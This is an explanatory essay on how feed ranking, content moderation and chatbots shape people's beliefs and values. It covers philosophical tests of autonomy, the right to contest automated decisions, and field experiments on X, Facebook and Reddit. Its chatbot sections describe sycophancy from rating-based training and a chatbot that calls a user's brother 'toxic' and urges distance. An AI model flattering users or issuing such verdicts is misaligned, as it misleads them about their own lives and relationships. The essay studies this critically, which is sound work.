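# Human Autonomy and the Right to Contest AI Decisions That Shape Beliefs and Values

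## Which AI decisions shape what people believe and value?

Artificial intelligence now selects and removes much of the information people see and answers many of their questions. Social media companies use it to choose which posts each user sees and to enforce rules about what users may post. Chatbots answer questions about facts, health, politics and personal conduct. Research drawing on philosophy, law and computer science examines how these systems affect human autonomy, which means governing one's life by beliefs and values that are one's own, and whether people have, or ought to have, a right to contest the systems' decisions. Most existing rights of that kind were developed for single decisions about a named person, such as the refusal of a loan, but AI seldom influences beliefs through decisions of that kind.

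An invented case shows the difference. Joan lives in a town whose council plans to sell the public sports ground. The local newspaper posts a story about the plan on a social network that Joan opens every day, but the network's software ranks it so low in her feed that she never sees it. A week later a neighbour mentions the sale, and Joan writes an angry post naming the councillor behind it. The network's software classes the post as harassment and removes it. That evening she quarrels with her brother, who thinks the town needs the money. She types her side of the quarrel into a chatbot and asks whether she was wrong. It replies that she was not, that her brother is "toxic", and that she should see less of him.

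The feed affects what Joan sees through a ranking system, which is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or results shown to each user. The system doesn't tell users what it leaves out, so Joan has no sign that the newspaper's story existed. The removal of her post affects what she may say. It is an example of content moderation, which covers a platform's decisions to remove, demote or leave up content, or to suspend accounts. A removal usually comes with a message, so Joan knows that something happened and when. The removal also affects her neighbours, who lose a post they might have read.

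A chatbot affects what a woman hears when she asks it for a judgement that concerns her brother. She chose to ask and can ignore the answer. But she sees only one answer, with no indication of the others that the same question might have produced, and her brother never learns of the judgement.

Chatbots do give verdicts of this sort. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. In a small share of them, Claude judged users' romantic partners, using labels such as "manipulative", "narcissistic" and "toxic", and users mostly accepted the labels. Nearly all the users who left moral judgements to Claude in this way had asked for a verdict, as Joan did.

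The line between ranking and removal is less sharp than Joan's case suggests, because a platform can also demote a post, leaving it up but showing it to fewer people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network as users share it. Cutting each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% barely changed its reach, but cutting it by 20% reduced its reach tenfold. He attaches no importance to the exact numbers, which come from a simplified model, but on real platforms too, a slight demotion can have a drastic effect. Nobody notices, because the post still appears in followers' feeds and reach varies so much between posts that a poor result doesn't look suspicious. Some users make the opposite mistake and blame demotion when a post simply did badly. If the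 platform had demoted Joan's post, she would probably never have known there was anything to dispute.

### Decisions about a person

Most rules on automated decisions address matters such as credit and employment, rather than decisions that shape beliefs and values. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), a page by the US digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, lists landlords, employers, courts, government agencies, insurers, police and social media platforms among the users of such systems, and calls for due process for the people affected. When a lender refuses someone credit or an employer dismisses her because of a score, she can usually say who made the decision, when, and what she lost.

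Pursuit (2021), a University of Melbourne publication, describes two such cases. In 2020, when the pandemic kept British pupils from sitting their exams, the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set their final grades. Pupils had no way to appeal. After protests, teachers' assessments replaced the algorithm's results. In Houston, seven teachers and their union sued in 2014 over the use of a performance score to end teachers' contracts. They argued successfully that this breached their constitutional right to due process, because they had too little information to challenge their dismissal meaningfully. The company that built the scoring system had treated its equations and code as trade secrets.

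The Houston teachers had something very clear to contest, and they still needed a court. The removal of Joan's post resembles their case in the ways that matter, because it involves a decision, a date, a rule she supposedly broke, and a company that knows it acted. The low rank of the newspaper's story has none of these. It took away nothing that Joan knew she had, and it is hard to say what the correct rank would have been.

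### How a ranking system picks posts

In outline the large platforms all follow the same procedure, which Narayanan sets out in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay:

1. The software cuts the enormous number of posts it could show down to a few hundred candidates.
2. For each candidate it estimates how likely this user is to like it, comment on it or reshare it, or how long she will watch it.
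3. It multiplies each estimate by a weight, a number that sets how much that action counts, and adds up the results to get a score.
4. It sorts the candidates by score, with some adjustments, for instance so that one busy poster does not fill the whole feed.

The estimates come mostly from past behaviour. The software uses data on how people with similar records reacted to similar posts. Such records grow quickly. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of her reactions to more than half a million videos.

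The weights come from people. In 2018 Facebook adopted a score that it called "meaningful social interactions", and its staff gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. In 2020 they cut the figure to 1.5. Some invented numbers show what such a change does. Suppose Joan has a 5% chance of liking the story about the sports ground and a 0.1% chance of resharing it, while for a post about a celebrity feud the chances are 2% and 1%. Leaving out every other kind of reaction, the scores are:

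| | Sports ground story | Celebrity feud |
|---|---|---|
| Reshare counts as 30 likes | 0.05 + 30 × 0.001 = 0.08 | 0.02 + 30 × 0.01 = 0.32 |
| Reshare counts as 1.5 likes | 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.001 = 0.0515 | 0.02 + 1.5 × 0.01 = 0.035 |

The feud scores four times as high as the story with the older weight but lower than the story with the newer one, although nothing about Joan or either post has changed. She often never sees a post that is ranked low. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it began to rank posts, users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

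Staff choose what the software should predict, how much each reaction counts and which kinds of post to demote, but no employee looked at the newspaper's story and decided to keep it from Joan. Staff often fail to foresee the results of their choices. Facebook introduced its 2018 score to favour posts from friends and family over those from media and brands. By 2019 the company had realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. The 2020 correction left the weight for comments high. Narayanan suspects that it simply shifted the reward to divisive posts, which draw comments, but he acknowledges that only further internal documents could confirm or refute this.

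Other choices were deliberate. In early 2021 Facebook used surveys of its users to train a model to identify posts that were "bad for the world". The first version held back objectionable posts, but people then opened the app less often, and the company deployed a weaker version.

Ranking software also learns from what people do, which can differ from what they would endorse on reflection. Google researchers explained in 2016 that they trained YouTube's system on what people watched rather than their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because they had vastly more data on watching. An angry video that a viewer finishes and later regrets therefore counts as a success. If Joan believes that a citizen ought to follow her council's business, that belief affects the score only to the extent that it shows in her clicks. The predictions are also not very good for any single person. On most platforms,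 users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts that the software recommends, so a bad guess about one post is normal and gives Joan little ground for complaint by itself.

The method has not changed much since. X, formerly Twitter, published its ranking code in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the code predicts fifteen actions a user might take, including blocking an account or reporting a post, and combines the predictions in a weighted score. Published code helps outsiders only while it is up to date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, which discusses an earlier release of the company's code, points out that platforms change their weights often.

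### How a chatbot learns what to answer

The process behind the word "toxic" takes longer to describe than Facebook's formula. Sharma and colleagues outline how companies usually train a chatbot. A company first trains a language model on a very large body of text, which teaches it to produce plausible writing of every kind. People then judge the model's answers, and the company trains a second model, the preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, the company adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score better with the preference model. Many companies now also write documents, which some call constitutions, describing how the chatbot should behave, and generate further training examples from them. Human ratings are still central to training.

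Company staff decide what to ask of the raters and what to put in the constitution, and the raters decide which answer they prefer. None of these people had Joan's brother in mind or chose the word.

A known weakness of training on ratings is that it can encourage sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree or flatter at the expense of accuracy. Raters judge an answer soon after reading it, when an answer that takes their side tends to please them, whatever its later effects. Consistent with this, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, taking over their moral judgements or making their personal decisions for them. The study leaves open whether this may be a fault in training on short-term approval or whether people may really want to hand some judgements over. Either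 way, Joan would be more likely to give the answer about her brother a thumbs-up than to complain about it.

### What Joan could do about it

Deliberation is weighing reasons, alone or with others, before deciding what to believe, value or do. The chatbot's verdict may have replaced Joan's deliberation about her brother, while she had nothing to deliberate about in the case of the news story because it was buried. Whether either reduced her autonomy depends on what makes a belief or value a person's own, which philosophers disagree about.

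Human oversight is a person's power to check, correct or stop an automated decision. A moderator who reviews a post before the software removes it and an engineer who can switch off a faulty filter both have that power. An appeal is a request that someone review a decision already made and reverse it if it was wrong. Contestability is broader and applies to the whole decision system. A system is contestable if the people it affects can challenge its decisions and get them changed.

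According to Pursuit, the AI ethics framework that Australia's government proposed in 2019 was the first to make contestability a separate principle. It called for an efficient process for people to challenge an algorithm's output or its use. If Joan appeals over her post, she is challenging an output. She might also object that a platform should not rank local news by how many people will reshare it, but that challenges a use, and an appeal form gives her no way to raise it.

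### A few settings, billions of people

Objections to a use of AI are more pressing when it reaches more people. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reported that Meta's apps (Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp) averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026. Some of those people only exchange private messages, so the audience for ranked feeds is smaller, though still very large. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT every week, according to Rocha (2026), in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*. Meta (2025) told investors it planned to merge its three main AI systems into one, which would make "trillions of recommendations" every day. Even two trillion would come to roughly 550 a day for each of Meta's daily users, more than anyone could appeal against individually or would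 want to.

An editor who buries the story about the sports ground affects one newspaper's readers, and a rival paper may print it. A new weight in Facebook's formula shifts every user's feed at the same time and in the same direction, so an effect too slight to notice in any one person could still matter for a whole electorate. The platforms' usual tests would miss such an effect. A company tries out a change on a random group of users and compares them with the rest, but Narayanan argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that damage to something everybody shares, such as democratic politics, affects both groups alike and leaves no difference to measure. An appeal that restores Joan's post would not change the weight either.

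Influence of this kind is not wrong in itself. No one has time to read everything, so every feed leaves most of it out, and Narayanan points out that a chronological feed also favours people who already have a large following. He credits ranking with finding material that no editor would bother to collect, such as news of restaurants in the small town where he lives. With different weights, the same software might have put the sports ground at the top of Joan's feed, which would also have influenced her. When does such influence wrong the person whose beliefs and values it shapes? And how can she challenge it, if she may not know that it happened and may by now judge it by the values it gave her?

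## When does an AI's influence take away a person's autonomy?

Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether a belief or value is a person's own. The tests mostly agree about brainwashing, so it takes milder cases to tell them apart. Here are four more invented episodes from Joan's life:

- The hidden posts: the council really is short of money, as Joan's brother says. Staff at the social network want the town to accept this, so they set the ranking system to bury any post that disputes it. Joan comes to believe it and never learns of the setting.
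- The open argument: Joan tells a chatbot that selling the sports ground would be wrong. It gives reasons for the sale, with figures that she can look up. She objects, it answers, and after an hour she has changed her mind.
- The checked answer: Joan asks a chatbot what she should think about the sale, and it advises her to oppose it. Before settling her view she reads the council's accounts and talks to two neighbours.
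- The swimming videos: Joan lingers on a video of people swimming in a cold lake, and for two years her feed shows her more and more of them. She takes up swimming and comes to love it. When she later reads how the feed chose the videos, she is glad that it did.

### Approving of one's own motives

In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them and the process of identifying meets certain conditions. He built on Harry Frankfurt's point that people have desires about their own desires. For example, a smoker can want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it.

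*Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999) sets out Dworkin's full formula for autonomy. The person must identify with her desires, goals and values, which Dworkin called authenticity. She must also have what he called procedural independence, meaning that no influence has made the process of identifying "in some way alien to the individual".

Joan identifies with her love of swimming, so it is authentic in Dworkin's sense. Whether it is also procedurally independent depends on what counts as an alien influence. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* lists psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and "unacceptable social conditioning", and adds that a theory of this kind still has to spell out its conditions. Most of that work lies in defining "unacceptable", since every upbringing conditions people.

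Dworkin later weakened the formula. He came to think that a brainwasher damages a person's capacity to accept or reject her motives, more than her acceptance of any particular motive, and so he defined autonomy as having that capacity. Vice objects that someone who has the capacity but never uses it would have no real control over her life. The objection applies to chatbots, because a user who is able to question the answers she gets, but adopts every one of them, would count as autonomous on Dworkin's later version.

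Autonomy doesn't require constant self-examination either. Vice argues that a person may act on a motive she assessed long ago, if she still stands by it. Dworkin was also judging whole lives, or long stretches of them, and by that measure none of the four episodes could take away Joan's autonomy. She might still lose autonomy with respect to one belief or one taste, much as some addicted smokers lack it with respect to smoking but otherwise govern their lives well enough.

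Whatever distorts a person's desires may also distort her reflection on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the resulting regress. If her approval of a desire needs checking, so does her approval of that approval, and so on without end. Most replies to this problem require the reflection to have come about in a certain way, for instance without manipulation.

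### Manipulation, persuasion and trust

Manipulation influences a person by bypassing her reasoning or exploiting its weak points, rather than by giving her reasons to weigh. Coercion attaches a penalty to one of her options without interfering with her reasoning. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) gives the example of an employer who wants unpaid overtime. The employer could threaten to fire the employee, which is coercion, or falsely claim that the company will fail without the extra hours, which is deceit, one of the most common means of manipulation. In both cases the employee acts on a genuine wish, to keep the job or to save the company, but the choice isn't autonomous. Showing that a user did what she wanted therefore doesn't show that she chose autonomously.

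Rational persuasion means giving someone reasons, and it succeeds only if they find those reasons good. The open argument is rational persuasion as long as the chatbot's figures are accurate and it hasn't left out the ones that favour Joan's side.

Testimony requires more trust, because the hearer believes something on another person's word, as when a stranger tells her that the last bus has gone. In ordinary deference, she lets someone else's judgement settle a question, as many patients do when a doctor chooses their treatment. Neither has to bypass her reasoning, because she knows whom she is relying on and can have good grounds for doing so, such as a doctor's training or a friend's record of being right.

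The staff who hid the posts gave Joan no such chance. Every post she read may have been accurate, and the belief she ended up with was true. But she concluded that nobody in town disagreed because she saw no disagreement in her feed, and the staff had created that absence by hiding posts. Their method would have worked equally well for a false belief. It also depended on her not knowing about the setting, whereas persuasion can usually still work when the person knows how it is being done. If Joan had known, she would have stopped trusting her feed on the subject.

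The swimming videos are harder to classify. The staff wanted Joan to keep watching, and the software found videos that had that effect, but nobody at the company wanted her to swim. Philosophers dispute whether manipulation requires an intention. If it does, no one manipulated Joan into swimming, although someone may have manipulated her into spending longer on the app. A test of autonomy based on how a value was formed can set intention aside.

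### Learning how a value came about

The philosopher John Christman proposed such a test in 1991. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions, which in plainer words are these:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire while attending to how it developed, or would not have resisted if she had attended.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
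3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The words "would have" in the first condition make the test usable for ranking systems, which nobody watches as they work. Joan paid no attention to how her feed was changing her tastes, so the result depends on how she would have reacted if she had paid attention.

Christman later reworked the test. In the version that Rubel and colleagues describe, a person's value is authentic if sustained critical reflection on it, including on how she acquired it, would not leave her alienated from it. She is alienated from a value, in his sense, if she finds that it cannot be part of any account of her life that she could accept. The reflection has to hold up over time and in a range of conditions. Joan's taste for swimming passes the test if she would remain content with it in a bad mood, say, or after a month without the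 app, but not if she is only glad for a moment when she reads about the feed.

Philosophers developed these accounts mainly for desires, and they are harder to apply to beliefs. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) mentions two ways of extending Frankfurt's account. In one, whether a belief is a person's own depends on a desire that person has. But unlike a love of swimming, a belief can be false, and being happy to hold it is no evidence that it is true.

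In the case of the hidden posts, Joan would surely object if she learned of the setting. She might then look up the council's accounts, find that the money really is short, and keep the same belief. She would have a new basis for it but could still complain about how she first came to hold it. Whether the belief is now her own is a separate question from whether someone wronged her in producing it, and a test that considers only her present attitude can settle at most one of them.

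Christman's second condition also leaves a gap. A feed could leave Joan's powers of reflection intact while supplying most of what she reflects on.

### Having something to choose from

Dworkin and Christman deal with what might be called authenticity, meaning whether a person's beliefs and values are really hers. Autonomy also has an external side, agency, which is her effective ability to make decisions and carry them out, and which requires options worth choosing between. An AI system can damage either side without affecting the other. When the network removed Joan's angry post, it left her opinion of the councillor unchanged but restricted how she could act on it.

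The philosopher Marina Oshana gives priority to external conditions. She imagines a woman who chooses a subservient role in her marriage, has reflected on that choice and finds the life wholly satisfying, but has no say in important decisions and no skills that would let her leave. Oshana denies that this woman is autonomous. In her opposite case, a successful, independent woman longs to defer to a controlling partner. Oshana considers this woman autonomous even though her life doesn't match her values. Under Christman's test, the independent woman is not autonomous, and the contented wife would be if reflecting on her history really did leave her at ease. Rubel and colleagues reply that the two philosophers still agree about most real cases, because oppressive circumstances tend to produce values that people would feel alienated from if they reflected.

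Oshana's view is one answer to a common objection, that nobody forms beliefs and values alone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics charge that autonomy promotes a harmful picture of the individual that overlooks relationships and dependency, and most philosophers of autonomy reply by making room for social ties in their accounts. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann 2008) distinguishes two ways of doing this. Some philosophers hold that relationships, such as those with good parents and teachers, help to cause autonomy. Others, including Oshana, hold that a person's social standing is part of what autonomy is.

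The objection defeats one crude complaint against AI, that a belief is foreign to Joan just because it came from outside her. Her language and most of her opinions came from outside her too. But on a relational account, it also matters who holds power over whom. Oshana thinks self-government requires that people can hold views that differ from those of the powerful without fear of reprisal, are free of misinformation that limits what they can do, and have some security against arbitrary interference.

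Rubel and colleagues illustrate the last of these with New York's police, who made more than 4.4 million brief street stops between 2004 and 2012. When the police searched for weapons during these stops, they found none 98.5% of the time. Each stop took a few minutes, but Rubel and colleagues argue that the programme as a whole took away residents' autonomy, because the stops were so frequent and so often unjustified that residents, mostly Black and Hispanic, lived at the whim of the police.

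Burying a post is much milder than stopping someone in the street, but the example shows that acts too small to protest individually can together justify a serious complaint. It also suggests that the hidden posts were only part of the problem in Joan's town, because the staff could have hidden posts on any subject, on either side, without telling anyone. The company's power to do this matters less where people have other sources of news, such as a lively newspaper and well-attended council meetings, than where they get all their news from the feed.

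An opposite objection is that AI may increase the autonomy of people whose social circle restricts it. Rubel and colleagues describe Bari, who lives in an isolated community with little money. Her family expects her to care for relatives, cook, and obey her husband. She has a lot of freedom in how she does these things but little control over the course of her life, and she may have come to prefer her life because she has known no other. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference.

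Suppose that Bari gets a phone and asks a chatbot about evening classes, or about what a married woman may own. Christman and Oshana both have reason to welcome the conversation, even though it may change her values and her family may blame the chatbot for the change. It gives Bari something to compare her life with, which can help her discover whether she is alienated from it. On Oshana's account, the conversation benefits Bari only if she can act on what she learns, so hearing about a class she can't afford would do little for her.

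None of this would excuse a company that quietly steered Bari towards leaving her husband because its staff disapproved of the marriage. She would then have a second authority over her life, one she couldn't see. Feeds can also produce adaptive preferences. If Joan's feed stopped showing her the town choir's concerts when it began showing her lakes, that may be partly why she prefers swimming to singing.

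### What people could reasonably endorse

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them* (2021), focus on the conduct of whoever affects a person rather than on that person's mind. Under their Reasonable Endorsement Test, an action is morally permissible only if it is allowable under "principles that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse". A person can endorse a principle because it agrees with her values or because it is a fair term of social cooperation. She can't reject a principle just because it hurts her, so an ineffective teacher can't reject every system that would identify her as ineffective.

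Rubel and colleagues' main example is IMPACT, a scoring system that the public schools of Washington, DC began to adopt in 2007. The schools fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2% of teachers in 2010 and the lowest 5% in 2011. Much of a teacher's score came from a statistical model that used pupils' yearly test results to estimate how much the teacher had contributed. Rubel and colleagues judge the system by four criteria and find that it fails all of them.

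The first is reliability. They cite the American Statistical Association's statement that, in most studies, teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores. The second is responsibility. Teachers aren't responsible for their pupils' poverty, and in the poorest of the city's eight wards, 88% of pupils came from low-income families. The third is the stakes. They think teachers could accept the same flawed scores as private feedback, but here people lost their jobs. The fourth is the relative burden, which probably fell hardest on teachers in the poorest wards, where many teachers from minority groups worked. One teacher did so well when evaluators watched her lessons that they asked to film her as a model for others, but the statistical part of her score lowered her overall result to average.

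Rubel and colleagues find the same faults in the Houston teachers' scores. The district refused to correct clerical errors, arguing that correcting them would mean rerunning the analysis and would "change all other teachers' reports".

The test applies to beliefs too, but not all of its criteria do. A feed doesn't grade Joan, so the responsibility criterion hardly applies. Reliability here means how accurate a picture of the world the feed gives her. The stakes are close to nothing for one low-ranked post, but may be considerable for a setting that covers a whole town before a council vote. Relative burden matters if the software holds back one group's posts more than another's. According to the paper, music recommendations favour some artists and some listeners' tastes over others, and what counts is whether people could accept the arrangement anyway.

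It is hard to see how the people of Joan's town could accept a principle that lets a company's staff secretly hide disagreement with any claim they believe is true. The townspeople would have to trust strangers, whose judgement they could not check, on a political question that is theirs to decide. They would be more likely to accept a published rule for demoting posts that independent checkers had found false. People would still argue about which objections to that rule were reasonable, and the test doesn't settle such arguments by itself.

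### Belief offloading

The accounts so far predate chatbots that answer almost any question in fluent prose. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, define belief offloading as using an outside resource, deliberately or not, to form, keep or revise a belief. They set three conditions for it:

1. Dependence: the person's commitment to a claim arises because of the system's output. The way the system framed, synthesised or recommended the claim must be a non-trivial cause of her adopting it.
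2. Commitment or action: she then endorses the claim, reasons from it, or acts on it as a guiding commitment.
3. Sustained conformity: her later reasoning and actions stay in line with what the system originally told her about the claim, even after the interaction has ended.

In one example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot which grocery shop to go to. It suggests Waitrose, which has a reputation for being posh. The newcomer goes there (dependence, then action) and keeps going (sustained conformity). Other people come to see the newcomer as part of a posh set, and eventually the newcomer does too. The newcomer never endorsed that identity and might have chosen the cheaper ALDI without the suggestion. In a contrasting version, the user asks for a nearby shop with good prices and good products. The chatbot replies that Waitrose is closest and known for quality but costs more than an ALDI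 slightly further away. This user relies on the chatbot for the search but makes the decision, choosing ALDI.

The formal definition requires all three conditions, but Guingrich and colleagues also write that the first two may be enough, with the third marking the point where offloading becomes stable. One trip to Waitrose may therefore count as belief offloading under the looser reading, but not under the stricter one.

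Neither reading distinguishes offloading from learning from a teacher. If a history teacher explains that the First World War had several causes, and a pupil believes her, uses the idea in an essay and still holds it at forty, all three conditions are met. Guingrich and colleagues try to distinguish the two by arguing that human testimony passes on a belief held elsewhere, whereas an AI system generates or frames a claim in a way the user would not have come up with alone. But the teacher also framed her claim in a way the pupil would not have come up with alone, and a chatbot that gives the boiling point of water is only passing on a belief held elsewhere.

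Their distinction between offloading and delegation is more useful. Someone who delegates asks for research but decides for herself what to believe. Someone who offloads believes a claim mainly because the system endorsed it, or keeps believing it because the system keeps confirming it. Good teaching is closer to delegation, since it equips pupils to disagree with the teacher later. But autonomy can't require this for every belief. Most people accept that the Earth goes round the Sun because others told them so, and this doesn't make them less autonomous. A more realistic requirement is that the person has some reason to trust her source and some chance of finding out if it is wrong.

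Offloading is a kind of dependence that may or may not be harmful. This makes it different from situational disempowerment, which Sharma and colleagues use to mean having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgements that are not one's own, or acting in ways that don't fit one's values. Guingrich and colleagues treat offloading as a matter of degree and do not specify the minimum condition for a belief to count as one's own.

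### Where the accounts disagree

Applied to Joan's four episodes, the accounts give roughly these results:

| | Procedural independence | Christman's test | Oshana's account | Reasonable endorsement | Belief offloading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden posts | Fails: manipulation | Fails: she would have resisted | Suspect: unchecked power | Not permissible | Yes, if the belief lasts and guides her |
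| Open argument | Passes | Passes | Passes | Permissible if honest | Yes, by the letter of the conditions |
| Checked answer | Passes | Passes | Passes | Permissible if honest | No, if she kept the final say |
| Swimming videos | Unclear | Passes if her approval lasts | Depends on her other options | Depends on the feed's rules | Probably |

The hidden posts come out badly by almost every standard, even though what Joan ended up believing is true. The row below has an odder result. The chatbot's arguments were a real cause of Joan's new opinion, she acts on it and she keeps it, so she meets the three conditions for offloading a belief while doing what most philosophers would want her to do. Guingrich and colleagues have a milder category for exchanges like this, assisted offloading, in which users question the reasons they get. This makes it even clearer that the three conditions alone aren't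 enough to decide when to object.

If Joan checked the chatbot's answer, her autonomy depends on how good the check was. If she read the accounts ready to change her mind, the chatbot only gave her a starting point. But the chatbot also told her what to look for, and someone who searches a budget for reasons to oppose a sale will usually find a few. Her check is also less independent if the chatbot chose the documents. Reading other sources makes her independent of the first answer only if one of them could have led her to reject it.

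The accounts disagree most about Joan's swimming. Under Christman's test, her lasting approval nearly settles the question, and if the taste is harmless and she could drop it tomorrow, it seems fussy to insist that she has lost something. Oshana's approach also considers facts that the test leaves out, such as the choir's disappearance from her feed and the company's power to do the same with her politics. Both can be right, because Joan's love of swimming can be her own even if she has reason to object to the terms on which a company decides what she sees next.

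## How much do AI systems change what people believe and value?

The story of Joan's swimming assumes that a feed can give someone a new interest. Her viewing record couldn't prove this, because a woman who watches many swimming videos may have wanted to swim all along. To separate the two possibilities, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds or chatbots and then compare the groups. The largest of these experiments are about politics, and they measure opinions on policies, parties and politicians more often than values.

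### Turning a ranking system on and off

Some of the best evidence that ranking can change opinions comes from an experiment on the social network X. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users in the summer of 2023 and paid them to keep to one of two randomly assigned feeds for about seven weeks. One feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The other used X's ranking system, which left out some of those posts and added others from accounts the user didn't follow. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

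Before the study, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Some people in each group therefore had to switch, and the researchers could measure the effect of turning the ranking on separately from the effect of turning it off. The figures below are differences, in percentage points, from people who started on the same feed and stayed there:

| | Turned ranking on | Turned ranking off |
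|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to Republican issues such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Among people who turned the ranking off, no change differed reliably from zero. Among people who turned it on, a combined index of political attitudes moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the spread is bell-shaped, a shift of 0.12 moves someone from the middle of the group to a position more conservative than about 55% of it. That is a small change for one person, but it came from only seven weeks of ordinary app use. Neither switch affected which party people identified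 with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the one-way effect to the content of the ranked feed and how users responded to it. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. People who turned the ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end of the study, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the ranking off doesn't undo these follows, so users continue to see posts from accounts they found through the ranked feed.

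This is plausible, but nobody in the experiment turned the ranking on and later turned it off again. The experiment compared different people, and those who began on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, which may have made them react more strongly. The result held when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in personality. The group that began on the chronological feed was also fairly small, at about 1,200 people, and the effect seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

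If the explanation is right, some earlier results from Meta's platforms give less reason to think that ranking has little political effect. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of Facebook and Instagram users from ranked to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the apps and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. The study tested only what happens when people turn ranking off, which had no effect on X either. If ranking has most of its effect early, by changing whom people follow, such a test would find no change even on a platform where ranking had once mattered a good deal.

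*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes another Meta experiment, in which researchers cut what 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including belief in false claims and opinions of the candidates. Old habits of following can't easily explain this result, because the experiment reduced the like-minded content itself. The reduction may have been too small. Facebook may also have less political influence than X, since political news and information made up only a small fraction of what its users saw, whereas about half the posts in both of X's feeds were political.

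### Changing what the ranking favours

A ranked feed differs from a chronological one in many ways, so comparing the two can't show which kind of post affects people. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, varied exposure to one kind of post. They gave X users a browser extension that rearranged the feed before it appeared on screen. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved flagged posts far down some people's feeds and added extra ones to other people's.

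The 1,256 people who finished the study rated supporters of the opposing party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts gave ratings about 2.1 degrees higher than users whose feeds were unchanged, and those who saw more gave ratings about 2.5 degrees lower. Anger and sadness also fell in the first group and rose in the second while people were scrolling, but neither change was detectable in the survey afterwards. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so a company could probably make a change of this size without most of its users realising.

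A week may be too short to show what happens once people get used to a new feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a similar extension for six months around the 2024 US election, with 9,386 people who visited Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. Participants kept the platforms' own ranking or got one of five alternatives designed to improve what they saw. The first promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The second did the same and also demoted insults and moral outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that broke party stereotypes, and the fourth replaced them with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. The fifth added stories from 95 credible news outlets.

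Taken together, the alternative rankings lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. This gap has been widening by roughly 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so Stray and colleagues equate the change to about two and a half years of rising polarisation. That comparison makes the effect sound larger than it would seem to any participant. Two rankings had a reliable effect when tested alone: one that added news (0.044) and one that promoted constructive posts while demoting outrage (0.042).

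Both the effect and the evidence for it are modest. Only three of the ten main outcomes that Stray and colleagues named in advance changed reliably. They found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. They also found none on news knowledge, even from the ranking that added news. But the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most social media use happens, so a platform that changed its own ranking would probably have a greater effect. It might lose little by doing so. Active time fell by less than half a minute a day on Facebook and Reddit and rose by about a third of a minute on X, although participants reported slightly worse experiences overall.

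Like the platforms' own tests, these experiments miss any effect that reaches both groups alike. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes in its discussion of the Meta research that a ranking system may give users a reason to write different posts, for example, and people on chronological feeds read those posts too.

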